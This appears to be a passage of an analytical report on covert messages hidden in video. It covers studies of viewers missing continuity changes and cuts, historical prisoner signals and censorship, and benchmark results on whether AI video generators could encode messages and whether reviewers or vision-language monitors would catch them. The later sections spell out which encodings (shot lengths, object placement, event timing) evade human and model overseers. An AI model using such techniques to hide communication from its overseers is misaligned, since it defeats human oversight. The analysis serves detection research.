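The best-known experiments concern continuity errors, details that change between shots when they should have stayed the same. *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (Levin and Simons, 1997) tested viewers with short films in which objects changed at the cuts. *Watching you watch THERE WILL BE BLOOD* (Smith, 2011) describes one of these films, in which two women talk across a dinner table. It contains nine deliberate errors, including a scarf that changes colour and later disappears, plates that change colour, and hands that change position.

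The researchers told viewers to pay close attention but didn't mention the errors. Afterwards, only one viewer reported any change, vaguely sensing that the women's posture was different. The viewers then watched the film again with instructions to look for changes. On average, they found two of the nine, mostly those near the women's faces.

This experiment tests whether viewers compare one view with another. A viewer who didn't report the plates may never have looked at them, or may have seen both colours without connecting them. Simons argues that people can miss a change and still remember what was there before it, because they never compare the two views. *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects* supports this. In almost all conditions, viewers who had missed a change to a central object in a film still recognised the object later at a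 rate better than chance. A reviewer of the kitchen clip might therefore remember that the cup was on the right in one shot without realising that it had been on the left in the previous shot.

Viewers may not even see details at the edges of the picture. Smith recorded the eye movements of 11 adults during a scene from *There Will Be Blood* in which several men discuss a map on a table. The viewers mostly watched faces. They glanced at the map at the start, then ignored it except when a character gestured towards it. Smith argues that people who never look directly at a plate cannot remember its colour, and so cannot notice when it changes. An unused cup by the sink would probably get as little attention as the map, but most viewers would look at it when the woman picked it up.

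People can look at something and still miss a change in it. In other films by Levin and Simons, one actor began a simple action, such as getting up to answer a telephone, and a different person completed it after a cut. *Change blindness*, the two researchers' review of the field, reports that 67 per cent of viewers missed the substitution, although they could describe the action accurately. Simons also reports that no viewer noticed that a box had replaced a soda bottle while the camera briefly panned away.

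Simons and Levin explain such failures by suggesting that people remember the gist of a scene and assume that the details have stayed the same. The gist of the kitchen clip is that a woman is making tea, whichever side of the sink the cup is on and whatever the colour of the light. They also note some evidence that people detect changes in spatial layout more readily than changes in an object's properties. If that also holds for film, viewers would notice a cup that moves to the other side of the sink more easily than one that changes colour. The evidence on lighting comes mainly from film-makers' experience. Smith lists light that changes during a scene among the errors that audiences rarely notice on first viewing.

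### What a warning changes

Viewers who know what to look for do much better. Simons and Levin showed people a set of films, half with a change of actor, and told them to look for changes. The viewers had little trouble finding them. *Edit Blindness* (Smith and Henderson, 2008) puts the failure rate in this condition below 5 per cent.

That is a far better result than two errors out of nine at the dinner table, where the viewers had also received a warning. This is probably because a film with one actor leaves little doubt about what to check, while a table offers dozens of details. A reviewer told to check the cup in every shot has an easier task than one told to look for anything odd, who, like the dinner-table viewers, doesn't know which details to check.

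People also misjudge how much the warning matters. *Change blindness blindness* reports an experiment in which participants missed more changes in an incidental task than in an intentional one, with the greatest difference for complex scenes. Participants predicted equal success in both tasks, however. Reviewers may therefore believe they would have noticed a moving cup while checking for something else.

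The dinner-table result allows a rough estimate for the kitchen clip, assuming that a reviewer looking for changes has a two in nine chance of catching each move of the cup. If the sender puts the cup on either side equally often, it moves at about seven of the 14 cuts, and the reviewer has an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one move. Repeated moves would probably attract more attention than this calculation allows for. If the cup moves at only one cut in 20, the rate estimated earlier for honest clips, her chance falls to about 14 per cent. But she would also report a moving cup in about 14 per cent of honest clips, so her report would not help her tell whether a clip contained a message.

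More reviewers would help, but less than if each watched independently. If ten independent viewers each had a two-in-nine chance of noticing a given move, at least one would notice it 92 per cent of the time. Smith found, however, that people watching a moving scene mostly look at the same place at the same time. If all ten are watching the woman's face, they will all miss the cup. Asking each of them to watch a different part of the picture would avoid this.

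### Cuts that viewers miss

To read a code in shot lengths, a viewer must first find the cuts. Smith and Henderson tested how well people do this when it is their only task. After practising on a two-minute film, seven people watched five-minute excerpts from seven films, including *Blade Runner*, *Citizen Kane* and *Dancer in the Dark*, and pressed a button whenever they saw an edit. They missed 15.8 per cent of all edits, even though a cut replaces the entire picture.

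For a closer comparison, Smith and Henderson selected 117 straight cuts to similarly framed shots of people and sorted them by how much continued across the cut. A match-action cut falls in the middle of a movement that continues in the next shot. A gaze-match cut joins separate shots of two people looking towards each other. The last two columns of the table apply the miss rates to the 14 cuts of the kitchen clip, assuming that a viewer's misses are independent.

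| Type of cut | Cuts tested | Missed | Expected misses in 14 cuts | Chance of finding all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between scenes | 26 | 9.4% | 1.3 | 25% |
| Gaze match | 42 | 10.9% | 1.5 | 20% |
| Within a scene | 34 | 25.1% | 3.5 | 1.7% |
| Match-action | 15 | 32.4% | 4.5 | 0.4% |

The kitchen clip shows one person in one room, so its cuts belong in the lower half of the table. A reviewer pressing a button as it plays would almost certainly miss some of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were seven viewers and only 15 match-action cuts, but the differences between the lower two types and cuts between scenes were statistically significant.

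Smith and Henderson tracked their viewers' eyes and found little support for film editors' suggestion that blinks and rapid eye movements hide cuts. About 1 per cent of missed cuts coincided with a blink, the same share as for detected cuts. The researchers think that viewers were following the story without being asked to, which left less attention for the cuts.

A later experiment with 27 viewers identified some of the reasons people miss cuts. In *Match-Action*, Smith and Martin-Portugues Santacreu (2016) took match-action cuts from Hollywood films and removed the movement before the cut, after it, or both. They showed each version with and without sound. Viewers detected cuts faster and missed fewer of them when the movement after the cut was removed, but removing the movement before it had no effect. Without sound, most of the blindness to cuts disappeared, so watching with the sound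 off should help a reviewer find them.

These experiments tested whether viewers notice cuts and did not ask them to compare shot lengths. Still, people who miss a quarter of the cuts can't be expected to notice that the shots between them last either three seconds or five, so shot length is a good place to hide a message from someone who watches a clip once at normal speed.

Anyone who measures the shots with editing software can easily find a message encoded in their lengths. A viewer pressing a button at each cut would also be accurate enough to read the kitchen code, provided she caught every cut. In Smith and Henderson's experiment, average reaction times ranged from 0.41 seconds for gaze-match cuts to 0.56 seconds for match-action cuts. That difference of 0.15 seconds is too small to confuse a three-second shot with a five-second one, but it amounts to almost four frames, which is too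 much error for reading a frame-exact code.

Event timing falls between the two cases. Smith found that sudden movement draws the eye, so viewers would probably see a kettle click off or a door swing open against a still background. None of the experiments described here tested whether viewers notice that such events come early in some shots and late in others.

### Seeing codes that are not there

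A reviewer who notices variation must still decide whether it means anything, and innocent variation is common. Simons and Levin write that almost every cut in a film contains some continuity mistake. In *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*, for example, the pieces on a chessboard vanish from one shot to the next. A reviewer who treated every such error as a possible signal would flag most films.

Human intuition about randomness makes this harder. Psychologists studying the gambler's fallacy have long found that people expect a random series to alternate more often than it does, so they mistake ordinary runs for patterns. If a film-maker chose the length of each of the 15 kitchen shots by coin toss, 65 per cent of clips would contain a run of at least four equal lengths, and 35 per cent would contain a run of five or more. Either could look deliberate to someone searching for a code.

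A properly encrypted message would produce the same runs at the same rate, because its bits also behave like coin tosses. A strict alternation of long and short shots looks much more like a code, but an editor may have chosen it for rhythm. A reviewer who relies on her sense of pattern could therefore flag ordinary editing and miss a hidden message. The statistical tests described earlier do not depend on how deliberate a pattern looks.

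False alarms also become more likely when a reviewer can read a clip in several ways. Suppose that three features of a 15-shot clip vary at random. A reviewer turns each feature into 15 bits and reads them as three letters in a five-bit alphabet. If she checks the result against a list of 1,000 three-letter words, each reading has about a 3 per cent chance of producing a word. She can also swap the 0s and 1s, read the bits backwards, or do both, which gives 12 readings in all and about a 31 per cent chance of finding at least one word. US officials made a similar mistake in 2003, when they believed that Al Jazeera's broadcasts contained coded terrorist messages.

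The dinner-table experiment could not measure false alarms, because every viewer saw a film that contained changes. Simons points out that when only some of the pictures in a test change, researchers can use signal detection analysis to assess correct detections and false alarms together. If they counted only correct detections, a cautious reviewer would look worse than one who reports everything.

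### Help from software

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, could examine and compare the shots, listing the side of the cup, the colour of the light and the length of each one. Reviewers would then be spared the tasks that the film viewers did worst, but only if the list is accurate. If the cup never moved and the model misplaced it in one shot in 20, 54 per cent of its lists for a 15-shot clip would show a false move. A reviewer could check by eye the shots where the list shows a move.

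The reviewer would still have to decide whether the variation is a message. A correct list shows that the cup moved seven times, but not how often cups move in ordinary kitchen videos.

Telling generated video from camera footage is also a different skill from detecting coded messages, so accuracy at the first can't be used to measure accuracy at the second. If an honest customer and a sender both use the same generator, "AI-generated" is the correct label for both clips, and a reviewer could label every clip correctly without finding any messages.

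### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments described here tested whether viewers can tell scene choices that carry a message from ordinary ones. A test could use software to make pairs of clips that share a story, room and actor and differ only in the choice of cup, light and timing. Vanderbilt University's *Q&A* (2022) describes a project that uses a game engine to render films for studying whether viewers notice mismatched actions and changes such as the colour of a shirt.

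The choice of ordinary clips matters most. They should follow the habits of film-makers who hide no messages, and researchers would have to measure those habits first. A separate set of clips could carry random bits instead of a message. Viewers could tell these from clips with encrypted messages only by luck, but they might flag both more often than the ordinary clips. That would show that they were reacting to unusual variation rather than recognising a message.

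The test would also have to separate the three tasks. After each clip, researchers could ask viewers where the cup stood in a particular shot, then whether it ever moved, then whether they thought the clip contained a message. These questions reveal what the study is about, so each viewer could give only one incidental answer. The test would need separate groups for people with no warning, people with a general warning and people who know that the cup matters. Researchers should also ask viewers to describe any change they report, since some people say they noticed one when asked directly but can't say what it was.

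If half the clips carried messages, viewers who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. Reliably distinguishing 60 per cent accuracy from guessing would take about 200 independent judgements, a modest number for a psychology experiment. Because the researchers made the clips, they would know which ones carried messages and could calculate how often viewers missed a message and how often they reported one that wasn't there.

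The rarity of real messages affects human reviewers as it did the warden's statistical test. Reviewers who flag 80 per cent of message-bearing clips and 10 per cent of ordinary ones would be right about eight of every nine clips they flag in a laboratory test where half the clips carry messages. On a service where one clip in a thousand carries a message, they would flag about 125 ordinary clips for every message they found. They might also do worse than in the laboratory, because people who almost never find a target tend to stop looking carefully. At least one group in an experiment should therefore see messages only rarely.

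## Historical cases of hidden signals, missed signals and false alarms

Prison guards, postal censors and intelligence agencies have all done the reviewer's job outside the laboratory. Their cases differ in what carried the message, how much information it contained, who was watching, whether the watchers recognised it and how well the events were documented. Most known senders were prisoners or people trying to reach prisoners, and they had little chance to agree on a private code like the one in the kitchen clip. So they used signals the intended receivers already knew, such as Morse code, and hoped that the watchers either didn't know them or wouldn't think of them.

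### A word blinked on film

North Vietnamese forces shot down Jeremiah Denton, a US Navy commander, on 18 July 1965. On 2 May 1966 they had a Japanese television reporter interview him for propaganda. The National Archives' *Scenes From Hell* recounts that Denton said he got adequate food and clothing, but defied his captors' instructions by saying he fully supported his government. While he spoke, he blinked the word "torture" in Morse code, which represents each letter by a pattern of short and long signals.

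The word has seven letters, or 35 bits at five bits per letter. Business Insider's *Here's The 40-Second Tape Clip That Earned An American POW* shows a clip of the interview. If the word filled all 40 seconds, Denton was sending about 0.9 bits per second, slightly more than the kitchen clip's nominal 0.75.

This estimate is rough because it uses the length of the clip, which may differ from the length of the signal. In standard Morse, a long signal lasts three times as long as a short one, and the whole word, including gaps, takes as long as 57 short signals. If the word had filled 40 seconds, each long blink would have lasted 2.1 seconds. With short blinks of 0.3 seconds, the word would have taken 17 seconds, at about 2 bits per second. The U.S. Navy's *Passing of Rear Admiral Jeremiah A. Denton Jr., USN (Ret)* (2014) says that Denton spelled the word repeatedly, which would have made it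 easier to read without adding information.

Blinking was a good way for Jeremiah Denton to hide his message. Spelling "TORTURE" in Morse code takes 15 blinks, eight of them long. The University of Arizona's *Blinking on a quiz show offers clues to human response under stress* gives a usual rate of 20 blinks a minute for a person at rest and nearly twice that for contestants on a stressful quiz show. If Denton took 40 seconds, he blinked about 22 times a minute, and only the length of the blinks would have looked odd. If he took 17 seconds, he blinked 53 times a minute, which is faster than the contestants. He had an excuse for both the long blinks and the fast rate, because he pretended that the spotlights were blinding him, according to the New York Times obituary reproduced in HRANA's *Jeremiah A. Denton Jr., 89, Dies*.

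Denton's captors released the tape. According to the magazine introduction to an excerpt from his *When Hell Was In Session* (2013), it reached Japan with minor cuts, and a US network bought and aired it. Enough of the blinking survived the cuts for US naval intelligence to read the word. The National Archives calls the message the first clear confirmation that North Vietnam was torturing American prisoners. For an analyst who already suspected torture, the word answered a yes-or-no question, so the 35-bit signal provided at most one bit of new information.

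Accounts conflict on whether the North Vietnamese recognised the signal. The citation for Denton's Navy Cross, which Military Times reproduces, says they brutalised him again after somebody reported the blinking. The obituary also says they found out, but Alvin Townley, who wrote a history of the prisoners, says they never did. Denton thought they probably learned of it only when he received the medal in 1974, a year after he came home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jeremiah Denton, 89, famed Vietnam POW* (2014).

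Denton's opinion deserves some weight, since interrogators who knew about the blinks would probably have confronted him with them. The torture that followed the interview doesn't show whether they knew, because he had also defied them aloud and expected to suffer for that alone. The evidence for the signal itself is much stronger, because the National Archives holds the film and anyone who knows Morse can check it.

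### A gesture that passed until a magazine explained it

The crew of USS Pueblo, a ship gathering intelligence for the US Navy, used the raised middle finger as a signal that almost any American would understand. North Korea captured the ship on 23 January 1968 and held the 82 surviving crew members for 11 months. In June, the guards showed them two propaganda films in which someone made the gesture at the camera. According to Atlas Obscura's *North Korean Officials Had No Idea What Their Hostages Were Signaling*, the prisoners concluded that their captors didn't know what it meant, because the editors had left it in.

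The prisoners had, in effect, seen what the warden would let through before they sent anything. From then on they raised a middle finger whenever a camera appeared, and if anyone asked, they said it was a Hawaiian good luck sign. A viewer could learn from each picture only that the men were not the willing guests they seemed to be. That is at most one bit, and repeating the gesture in other pictures added little information.

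Some people who received the message misread it. According to Station HYPO's *Hell Week* (2025), one photograph was mailed to an uncle in Tacoma, Washington, and then passed to a local newspaper and the Associated Press. The Detroit News consulted deaf press operators who knew sign language and reported that the sailors were signalling "help". The New York Times and The Washington Post printed the picture prominently and left readers to interpret it.

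Time magazine then explained the gesture in a caption, and the North Koreans read it. The crew's account on RallyPoint dates this to late November. The guards beat the prisoners for days, in what the crew called "Hell Week". They also rechecked all their films and photographs of the crew for other gestures. Once somebody explains a signal that depends on the overseer's ignorance, the overseer can recognize it wherever it was used, including in material they approved months earlier.

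The crew also hid signals in their confessions. *The Release of the Crew of USS Pueblo (AGER-2), 23 December 1968* (Cox, 2019) prints the final confession that the North Koreans forced the captain, Lloyd Bucher, to sign. In it he says that he takes orders from comic-strip characters and wants to "paean" the North Korean navy, which he pronounced "pee on". Monash University's *The USS Pueblo Incident* adds that one prisoner wrote "this is a lie" in Morse code at the bottom of a confession. At five bits per letter, that ten-letter message carries 50 bits, far more than a raised finger does.

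The evidence is strong because the photographs survive and the crew's accounts agree with Cox's official Navy history that an American press article revealed what the gesture meant. It is also clearer than in Denton's case that the captors did not understand the signal, because they released the pictures themselves and their behaviour changed abruptly when they learned its meaning.

A prisoner has fewer ways to hide a signal when his overseers speak his language. American Heritage's *Obsequious Bow* quotes another American prisoner of war, who had to record a statement while three strangers listened through earphones. He realised that, unlike his usual guards, these men were fluent in English, so he read the whole text in a monotone. His friends and family decided that the voice wasn't his. He counted this as a partial success because they had noticed something was wrong, but they thought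 the recording was forged and didn't recognise the monotone as a sign of coercion.

### Morse code in a pop song

In 2010 the Colombian army commissioned a pop song, "Better Days", with a Morse code message in the music. It used the radio to reach soldiers whom FARC guerrillas were holding in the jungle. The army chose Morse because, according to Futility Closet's *Early Warning* (2020), the soldiers had learned it in basic training and the guerrillas probably wouldn't recognise it. In English the message reads "19 people rescued. You are next. Don't lose hope."

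The English version of the message has 37 letters and digits, or about 190 bits, though the Spanish original may differ somewhat in length. The BBC's *How a secret message in a Colombian song gave hostages hope* places the code at 1:31, 2:31 and 3:32, so the song lasts about four minutes and carries roughly 0.8 bits per second. If each of the three passages contains the whole message, the repetition helped listeners who missed it the first time but added no information. The song took eight months to prepare.

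The message had to be readable through static on whatever radios the guerrillas owned. Morse suits these conditions because a listener only has to tell long notes from short ones, much as a viewer of the kitchen code only has to tell five-second shots from three-second ones. The rhythm could still be readable when poor reception ruined the melody. The guards were passive wardens because they could not remove the notes from the song, although they could turn the radio off.

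Getting the song to its intended listeners was harder than getting it past the guards. Its makers used more than 130 rural radio stations instead of commercial ones. General Luis Mendieta, who had been rescued earlier that year, went on television to ask the rebels to let hostages have radios for company. His request was part of the plan, but it would have seemed to viewers like an act of kindness.

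The evidence that the song worked comes mainly from the people behind the operation. Morbid Streak (2015), a blog, reproduces a press report that puts the audience at three million and quotes a claim that some hostages heard the message and escaped. It doesn't give the number of hostages who understood the code. No one seems to have asked former guards whether they noticed it. The song's existence and wording are easy to verify because the recording is public, but its effect is hard to verify.

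### Censors who changed what they passed on

Unlike the FARC, which could not edit the radio, governments in the Second World War could edit almost everything that crossed their borders. British censors began with inspection. ScienceBlogs' *Hidden messages in a letter, a map and a fashion drawing* (2016) describes a 1939 manual that taught them to find messages in ordinary-looking letters and pictures. The blogger finds some of the examples hard to follow even with the manual and asks readers for help.

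Changing a message can be easier than finding out whether it contains a code. David Kahn's history of cryptology, *The Codebreakers* (1967), describes how American censors altered or stopped whole classes of material without evidence against any particular sender. They moved the hands on one shipment of watches in case the times spelled out a message, and they replaced loose stamps with others of the same total value. In its 1942 code of practice for broadcasters, the US Office of Censorship asked radio stations to refuse song requests made by telephone or telegram and to hold mailed requests for an unspecified time.

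The table gives estimates of what each measure removed. They are based on the number of options a sender had, assuming all were equally likely.

| Measure | What the sender could choose | Capacity removed | Cost to honest senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hands of a watch | Any of 720 minutes on the dial | 9.5 bits per watch | Almost none, since the buyer sets the time anyway |
| Replacing loose stamps | 20 ways to make ten cents from 1-, 2-, 3- and 5-cent stamps | 4.3 bits per ten cents | Almost none |
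| Delaying a song request | The hour at which the song plays, within a week | 7.4 bits per request | A birthday song may come too late |
| Rewording a telegram | One of two synonyms | 1 bit per word replaced | Lost nuance and possible confusion |
| Stopping chess by post | One of about 30 legal moves | 4.9 bits per move | The whole game |

A hundred watches in a fixed order could have carried about 950 bits, more than 20 times the kitchen clip's nominal total. The censors removed all of that capacity with almost no effect on the customer, because a watch's setting in transit doesn't matter to its owner. Chess players were affected more, since the move was the whole content of the letter and the censors could not change it without spoiling the game. Similarly, a raindrop in an animated backdrop can be altered with little effect on the video's purpose, but altering a logo in an advertisement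 would defeat it.

Rewording falls between the two. Kahn retells a story from the First World War about a censor who changed the telegram "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased". The recipient replied, "Is Father dead or deceased?" If the story is true, the change destroyed the signal and also exposed the people using it, because a grieving relative would hardly have cared about the difference. The story is too neat to be strong evidence, but rewording can have both effects. Regenerating a video from a description is the modern form of rewording.

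Mail censorship mostly burdened people who had nothing to hide. By Kahn's account, American censors opened about a million pieces of overseas mail a day. They removed crossword puzzles because they had no time to solve them, children's drawings because a scrawl might conceal a map, and the crosses that lovers used for kisses. If one letter in 100,000 contained a code, a rule applied to every letter would have affected 99,999 honest correspondents for each spy.

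Historians know far more about the censors' rules than about their results. Hall's *Secret Codes in the Second World War* introduces a collection of more than 17,000 images from British censorship files and describes how hard it was for censors to decipher hidden messages. If a censor turned the hands of the watches in a shipment without recording their original positions, nobody can now tell whether the shipment contained a message.

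### Codes that nobody confirmed

On 10 October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the US national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned the heads of the American television networks and asked them to be careful about broadcasting recorded statements by Osama bin Laden. In the briefing transcript published by Scoop, the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said that the tapes were propaganda at best and that at worst bin Laden "could be issuing orders" to his followers. PBS NewsHour's *Administration Cautions Networks* (2001) notes that Rice's call was a request, not an order. Five networks agreed to limits, as Sobieraj reported in *White house urges care in airing tapes*.

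Fleischer did not say how a message might be hidden. It could have been in the words, the clothes, the position of a rifle or the date of release, and none of these reports identifies a message or anyone who received one. If the networks had cut the tapes or had a newsreader paraphrase them, they would have removed most visual signals but also limited what Americans saw of a major news story. A determined follower with a satellite dish could still have watched the originals, because both of that week's tapes had come through Al Jazeera, the television channel based in Qatar.

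This alarm was unconfirmed, but nobody has shown that it was false. That would require ruling out every code that bin Laden and his followers might have agreed on, and no study of the tapes could rule out a code in which the mere appearance of a tape meant "go ahead".

A more specific alarm in December 2003 led the US government to raise its terror alert from yellow to orange just before Christmas, and airlines cancelled almost 30 international flights. Eighteen months later NBC News reported, in a story preserved by the mailing list Information Security News, that the key intelligence had been a mistaken CIA analysis. Analysts had thought that the headlines moving across the bottom of Al Jazeera's screen concealed messages from al-Qaeda. Younge's *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages* lists the supposed contents as dates, flight numbers and the coordinates of targets that included the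 White House and Tappahannock, Virginia, a town of 2,000 people.

The claim came from Dennis Montgomery, a government contractor. In Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009), the reporter Aram Roston says that Montgomery had a two-year degree in medical technology and claimed to find numbers in the broadcasts in the form of bar codes. According to PBS, the White House at one point considered ordering a passenger plane shot down over the Atlantic because of his information. Some of the cancelled flights were French, and French officials demanded his software and gave it to a team of engineers, who concluded that it was a hoax because the picture had too few pixels to hold the messages.

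That argument rules out Montgomery's bar codes but not every possible code. A date within a year takes 8.5 bits, a four-digit flight number 13.3, and a place on Earth to the nearest square kilometre 29, or about 51 bits in total. The wording of a few headlines could carry that much without hiding anything in the pixels. The engineers could refute Montgomery because he had described a method they could examine. Nobody could test the White House's suspicion in 2001 because it included no such detail.

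Numbers that look meaningful are also easy to find by chance. Any latitude and longitude mark a point on the Earth, and about one random point in 50 lies in the United States. Someone who extracted 5,000 pairs of random coordinates could expect nearly 100 American "targets", most of them in obscure places like Tappahannock. Montgomery may instead have made the numbers up. Analysts could have tested either explanation by running the software on broadcasts from an unrelated channel and seeing whether it found targets there too.

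Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists, Steganography, and False Alarms*, drew a broader conclusion from the NBC story, writing that the reports of terrorists hiding messages in television broadcasts "were all false alarms". The NBC story supports that conclusion for the 2003 alert, but it does not cover the 2001 tapes, in which no evidence of a code has come to light.

### The cases that are missing

The last column of the table gives the reason why each case is known at all.

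| Case | Carrier | Message | Did the overseers recognise it? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, 1966 | Length of blinks | 35 bits | Disputed; perhaps not before 1974 | The Navy gave him a medal for it |
| Pueblo, 1968 | Raised finger in photographs | At most 1 bit per picture | Not for several months | Time explained it |
| "Better Days", 2010 | Length of notes | About 190 bits | Apparently not | The makers described it |
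| Bin Laden tapes, 2001 | Never specified | Unknown | They suspected a code but published no proof | The White House announced its concern |
| Al Jazeera, 2003 | Headline text or "bar codes" | Supposed dates, flights and coordinates | They saw one that was not there | Officials told NBC News |

In all three genuine cases, somebody on the sender's or receiver's side revealed the signal. Denton came home, and the Pueblo's crew wrote memoirs. According to the BBC's *Colombia's life-saving pop song*, the makers of "Better Days" could speak only after the government declassified its files. Had those files stayed secret, people would still take it for an ordinary pop song and wouldn't count it as a successful hidden message.

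Overseers also have reasons to keep quiet. A prison that catches a man blinking in Morse code may destroy the tape, and an intelligence service that breaks a code may keep this secret so that it can go on reading the messages. The number of public cases therefore does not show how often overseers succeed. Suppose that 100 prisoners send signals, the guards catch 90 without telling anyone, and five of the other ten later publish their stories. The public record then shows five signals that got through and none that were caught. If the guards instead catch only one prisoner and put him on public trial, and the other 99 never talk, the record shows one signal caught and none that got through.

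The rate of false alarms is also impossible to calculate. The 2003 alert became public because it disrupted flights. When an analyst suspects a code and finds nothing, there is no news story, and nobody recorded how many broadcasts the CIA examined without raising an alarm. Laboratory experiments on noticing don't have this problem, because researchers know exactly what they put in the films.

Photographs and expert opinions may never settle whether a signal was real. A 2016 forum thread, jefficator's *Jeremiah Denton blinked Morse Code as a POW. Who figured that out?*, quotes an official review of June 1992 images of a Vietnamese prison. One outside consultant was 100 per cent confident that he saw "GX 2527" in a nearby field. This matched the authenticator (personal identification code) of an American serviceman who was still missing. Six analysts then examined the marks and agreed that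 they were too haphazard to be a deliberate distress signal.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears. More than 2,200 Americans were still missing from the war, and if only 1,000 of them had different four-digit authenticators, a random four-digit number would have had a one in ten chance of matching one. The six analysts may well have been right, but the images alone cannot show whether the marks were a missed signal or a false alarm.

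## What has been observed in current AI models

Jeremiah Denton could signal on film because he controlled his eyelids, used a code the US Navy also knew, had a reason to use it and reached viewers who could read it. A video model that sent hidden messages of its own accord would need the same four things: control over scene details, a code it shares with a receiver, a reason to use it, and a receiver able to read the video. When a person supplies the code and the reason, the model only has to follow instructions. Researchers have measured current models' control over scene details and their ability to read video. In the work described below, researchers tested shared codes between models only in written words. That work provides almost no evidence about whether a video model would have a reason to use such a code.

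### Control over the scene

The most detailed measurements concern shot timing. In *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 video generators scripts that set the start, end, content and camera position of every shot and the transition to the next one. The 300 scripts were for videos of 4, 8 or 15 seconds. Older generators often failed to make the requested cuts, and Hailuo 2.3 produced only 21 per cent of the transitions in the shorter scripts. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, two of the newest systems tested, produced 97 per cent.

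Their timing score is e<sup>−E/T</sup>, shown out of 100, where T is the length of the video and E is the sum of the timing errors in seconds, plus penalties for missing or surplus shots. A misplaced cut counts twice because it moves the end of one shot and the start of the next. The last column of the table shows how far from its requested time a single cut would have to be to produce each score in a 4-second clip with no other errors.

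| System | Requested transitions that appeared | Timing score | Equivalent error of one cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiShotMaster | 99.4% | 87.0 | 0.28 s |
| Kling 3.0 | 97.4% | 82.4 | 0.39 s |
| Sora 2 Pro | 98.2% | 77.6 | 0.51 s |
| Seedance 2.0 | 97.1% | 70.0 | 0.71 s |
| Veo 3.1 | 87.3% | 51.0 | 1.35 s |

The kitchen code's two shot lengths differ by two seconds, so it tolerates an error of just under a second in either. If Kling 3.0 misplaced both ends of a shot by 0.39 seconds in opposite directions, the receiver would still read the right bit. With errors of 0.71 seconds, the length could be wrong by 1.4 seconds, enough to flip the bit. A code that reads lengths to the nearest half second would often fail with every system in the table.

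The kitchen clip also has 15 shots, while the longest scripts have six. Generators built to produce several shots got the number right in 81 per cent of videos at best, and this fell to 60 per cent as the scripts asked for more shots. One extra shot would shift every later bit. These limits apply to a model that makes the whole video in one pass, but a sender who generates each shot separately and trims it with editing software can place every cut on an exact frame.

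Video models place objects fairly well as long as the objects stay still. In *VTR-Bench* (2026), Kling 3.0 satisfied 81 per cent of the checks on spatial relationships and Seedance 2.5 satisfied 75 per cent. In *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 both scored 80 per cent for arranging text and graphics as requested. Movement is harder. In *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026), Seedance 2.5 scored only 32 per cent when objects had to change position during a video, compared with 87 per cent when an object's attributes had to change. The exact values suggest that each test used about 30 prompts, so these two scores are rough. The kitchen code avoids this difficulty because its cup changes sides only between shots.

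*Seedance 2.0* (2026), the developer's report on the model of that name, gives it 3.21 for following instructions on lighting and colour tone, the highest rating of six systems. Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1 both get 2.79. The developer was judging its own product, and these ratings don't translate into error rates. Work on still images suggests that models render coarse colour choices more reliably than fine ones. *GenColorBench* (2025) found that accuracy was 8 to 20 per cent lower for intermediate colours than for basic ones. *Paint-Anything* (2026) reports that when prompts gave exact numerical colours, a system designed for the task scored 58 out of 100 and a standard image model scored 34.

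The evidence is weakest for event timing. Seedance 2.5 scored 60 per cent for showing movements in the requested order, which is easier than showing them at a requested moment. In one example from *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Sora 2 was prompted to reveal several elements one after another but showed them almost simultaneously. *When Numbers Speak* (2026) found that even leading commercial generators often show the wrong number of objects.

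Video generators tend to default to common choices. In tests by Huang and colleagues, requests for an eye-level camera scored 76 out of 100, while requests for a tilted one scored 14. When a generator missed the request, it usually produced a static, wider or eye-level view. This limits a sender's use of unusual choices, which carry the most information because they are rare.

### Reading the scene back

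A receiver can find hard cuts with software. Huang and colleagues' detection system identified 58 of 59 hard cuts in a test set of 150 generated videos, and its overall score implies about five false detections. At that miss rate, it would find all 14 cuts in 79 per cent of kitchen clips. Gradual transitions are harder to detect, and the system identified 18 of 25 wipes. Accuracy also depends heavily on the software used. PySceneDetect, a widely used older program, scored 0.70 on hard cuts, compared with 0.95 for the new system.

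How accurately models can tell which side an object is on depends on the picture. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models on a simple left-or-right test with still images. On the deliberately complex pictures in *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was right in 76 per cent of "left of" cases and 83 per cent of "right of" cases. Telling which side of a sink a cup is on is closer to the simple test, unless the camera moves or the woman blocks the view.

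Vision-language models are much worse at reading brief events than lasting changes. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 2,190 simple 24-second videos in which a ball hit walls, something blinked, or an object switched between lasting states. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to count the events and say when each occurred. It counted up to 12 lasting changes with at least 80 per cent reliability when they came one or two seconds apart. It did not reach that level even for a single blink.

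The model received one frame per second, so it could miss anything that happened between frames. It reported only 14 per cent of blinks at roughly the right time, compared with 48 per cent of lasting changes. It would probably have missed Denton's message. A cup that stays put for a whole shot is like a lasting change, while a kettle clicking off is more like a blink, though Baskar and colleagues tested neither.

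Supplying more frames did not solve the problem. At four frames per second, the share of correct counts for the bouncing ball rose from 20 to 29 per cent, but the reported times matched the real events even less often. A correct count would not be enough to read an event-timing code, because the receiver needs the times. Ordinary motion-detection software might do better.

The same weakness affects an overseer who relies on a vision-language model to spot anomalies. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, detected 91 per cent of spatial anomalies but only 31 per cent of temporal ones. Models flagged inserted objects and colour shifts but described shuffled frames and reversed actions as normal.

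### What the two error rates allow

Errors in generating and reading a scene combine. Suppose the generator puts the cup on the wrong side in 19 per cent of shots, in line with Kling 3.0's score, and the receiver never misreads it. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives a capacity of 0.30 bit per cup position, or 4.5 bits for a 15-shot clip, compared with 15 bits if there were no errors. If the receiver also misreads one position in five, the total error rate rises to 31 per cent and the capacity falls to 0.10 bit per position, or 1.5 bits per clip.

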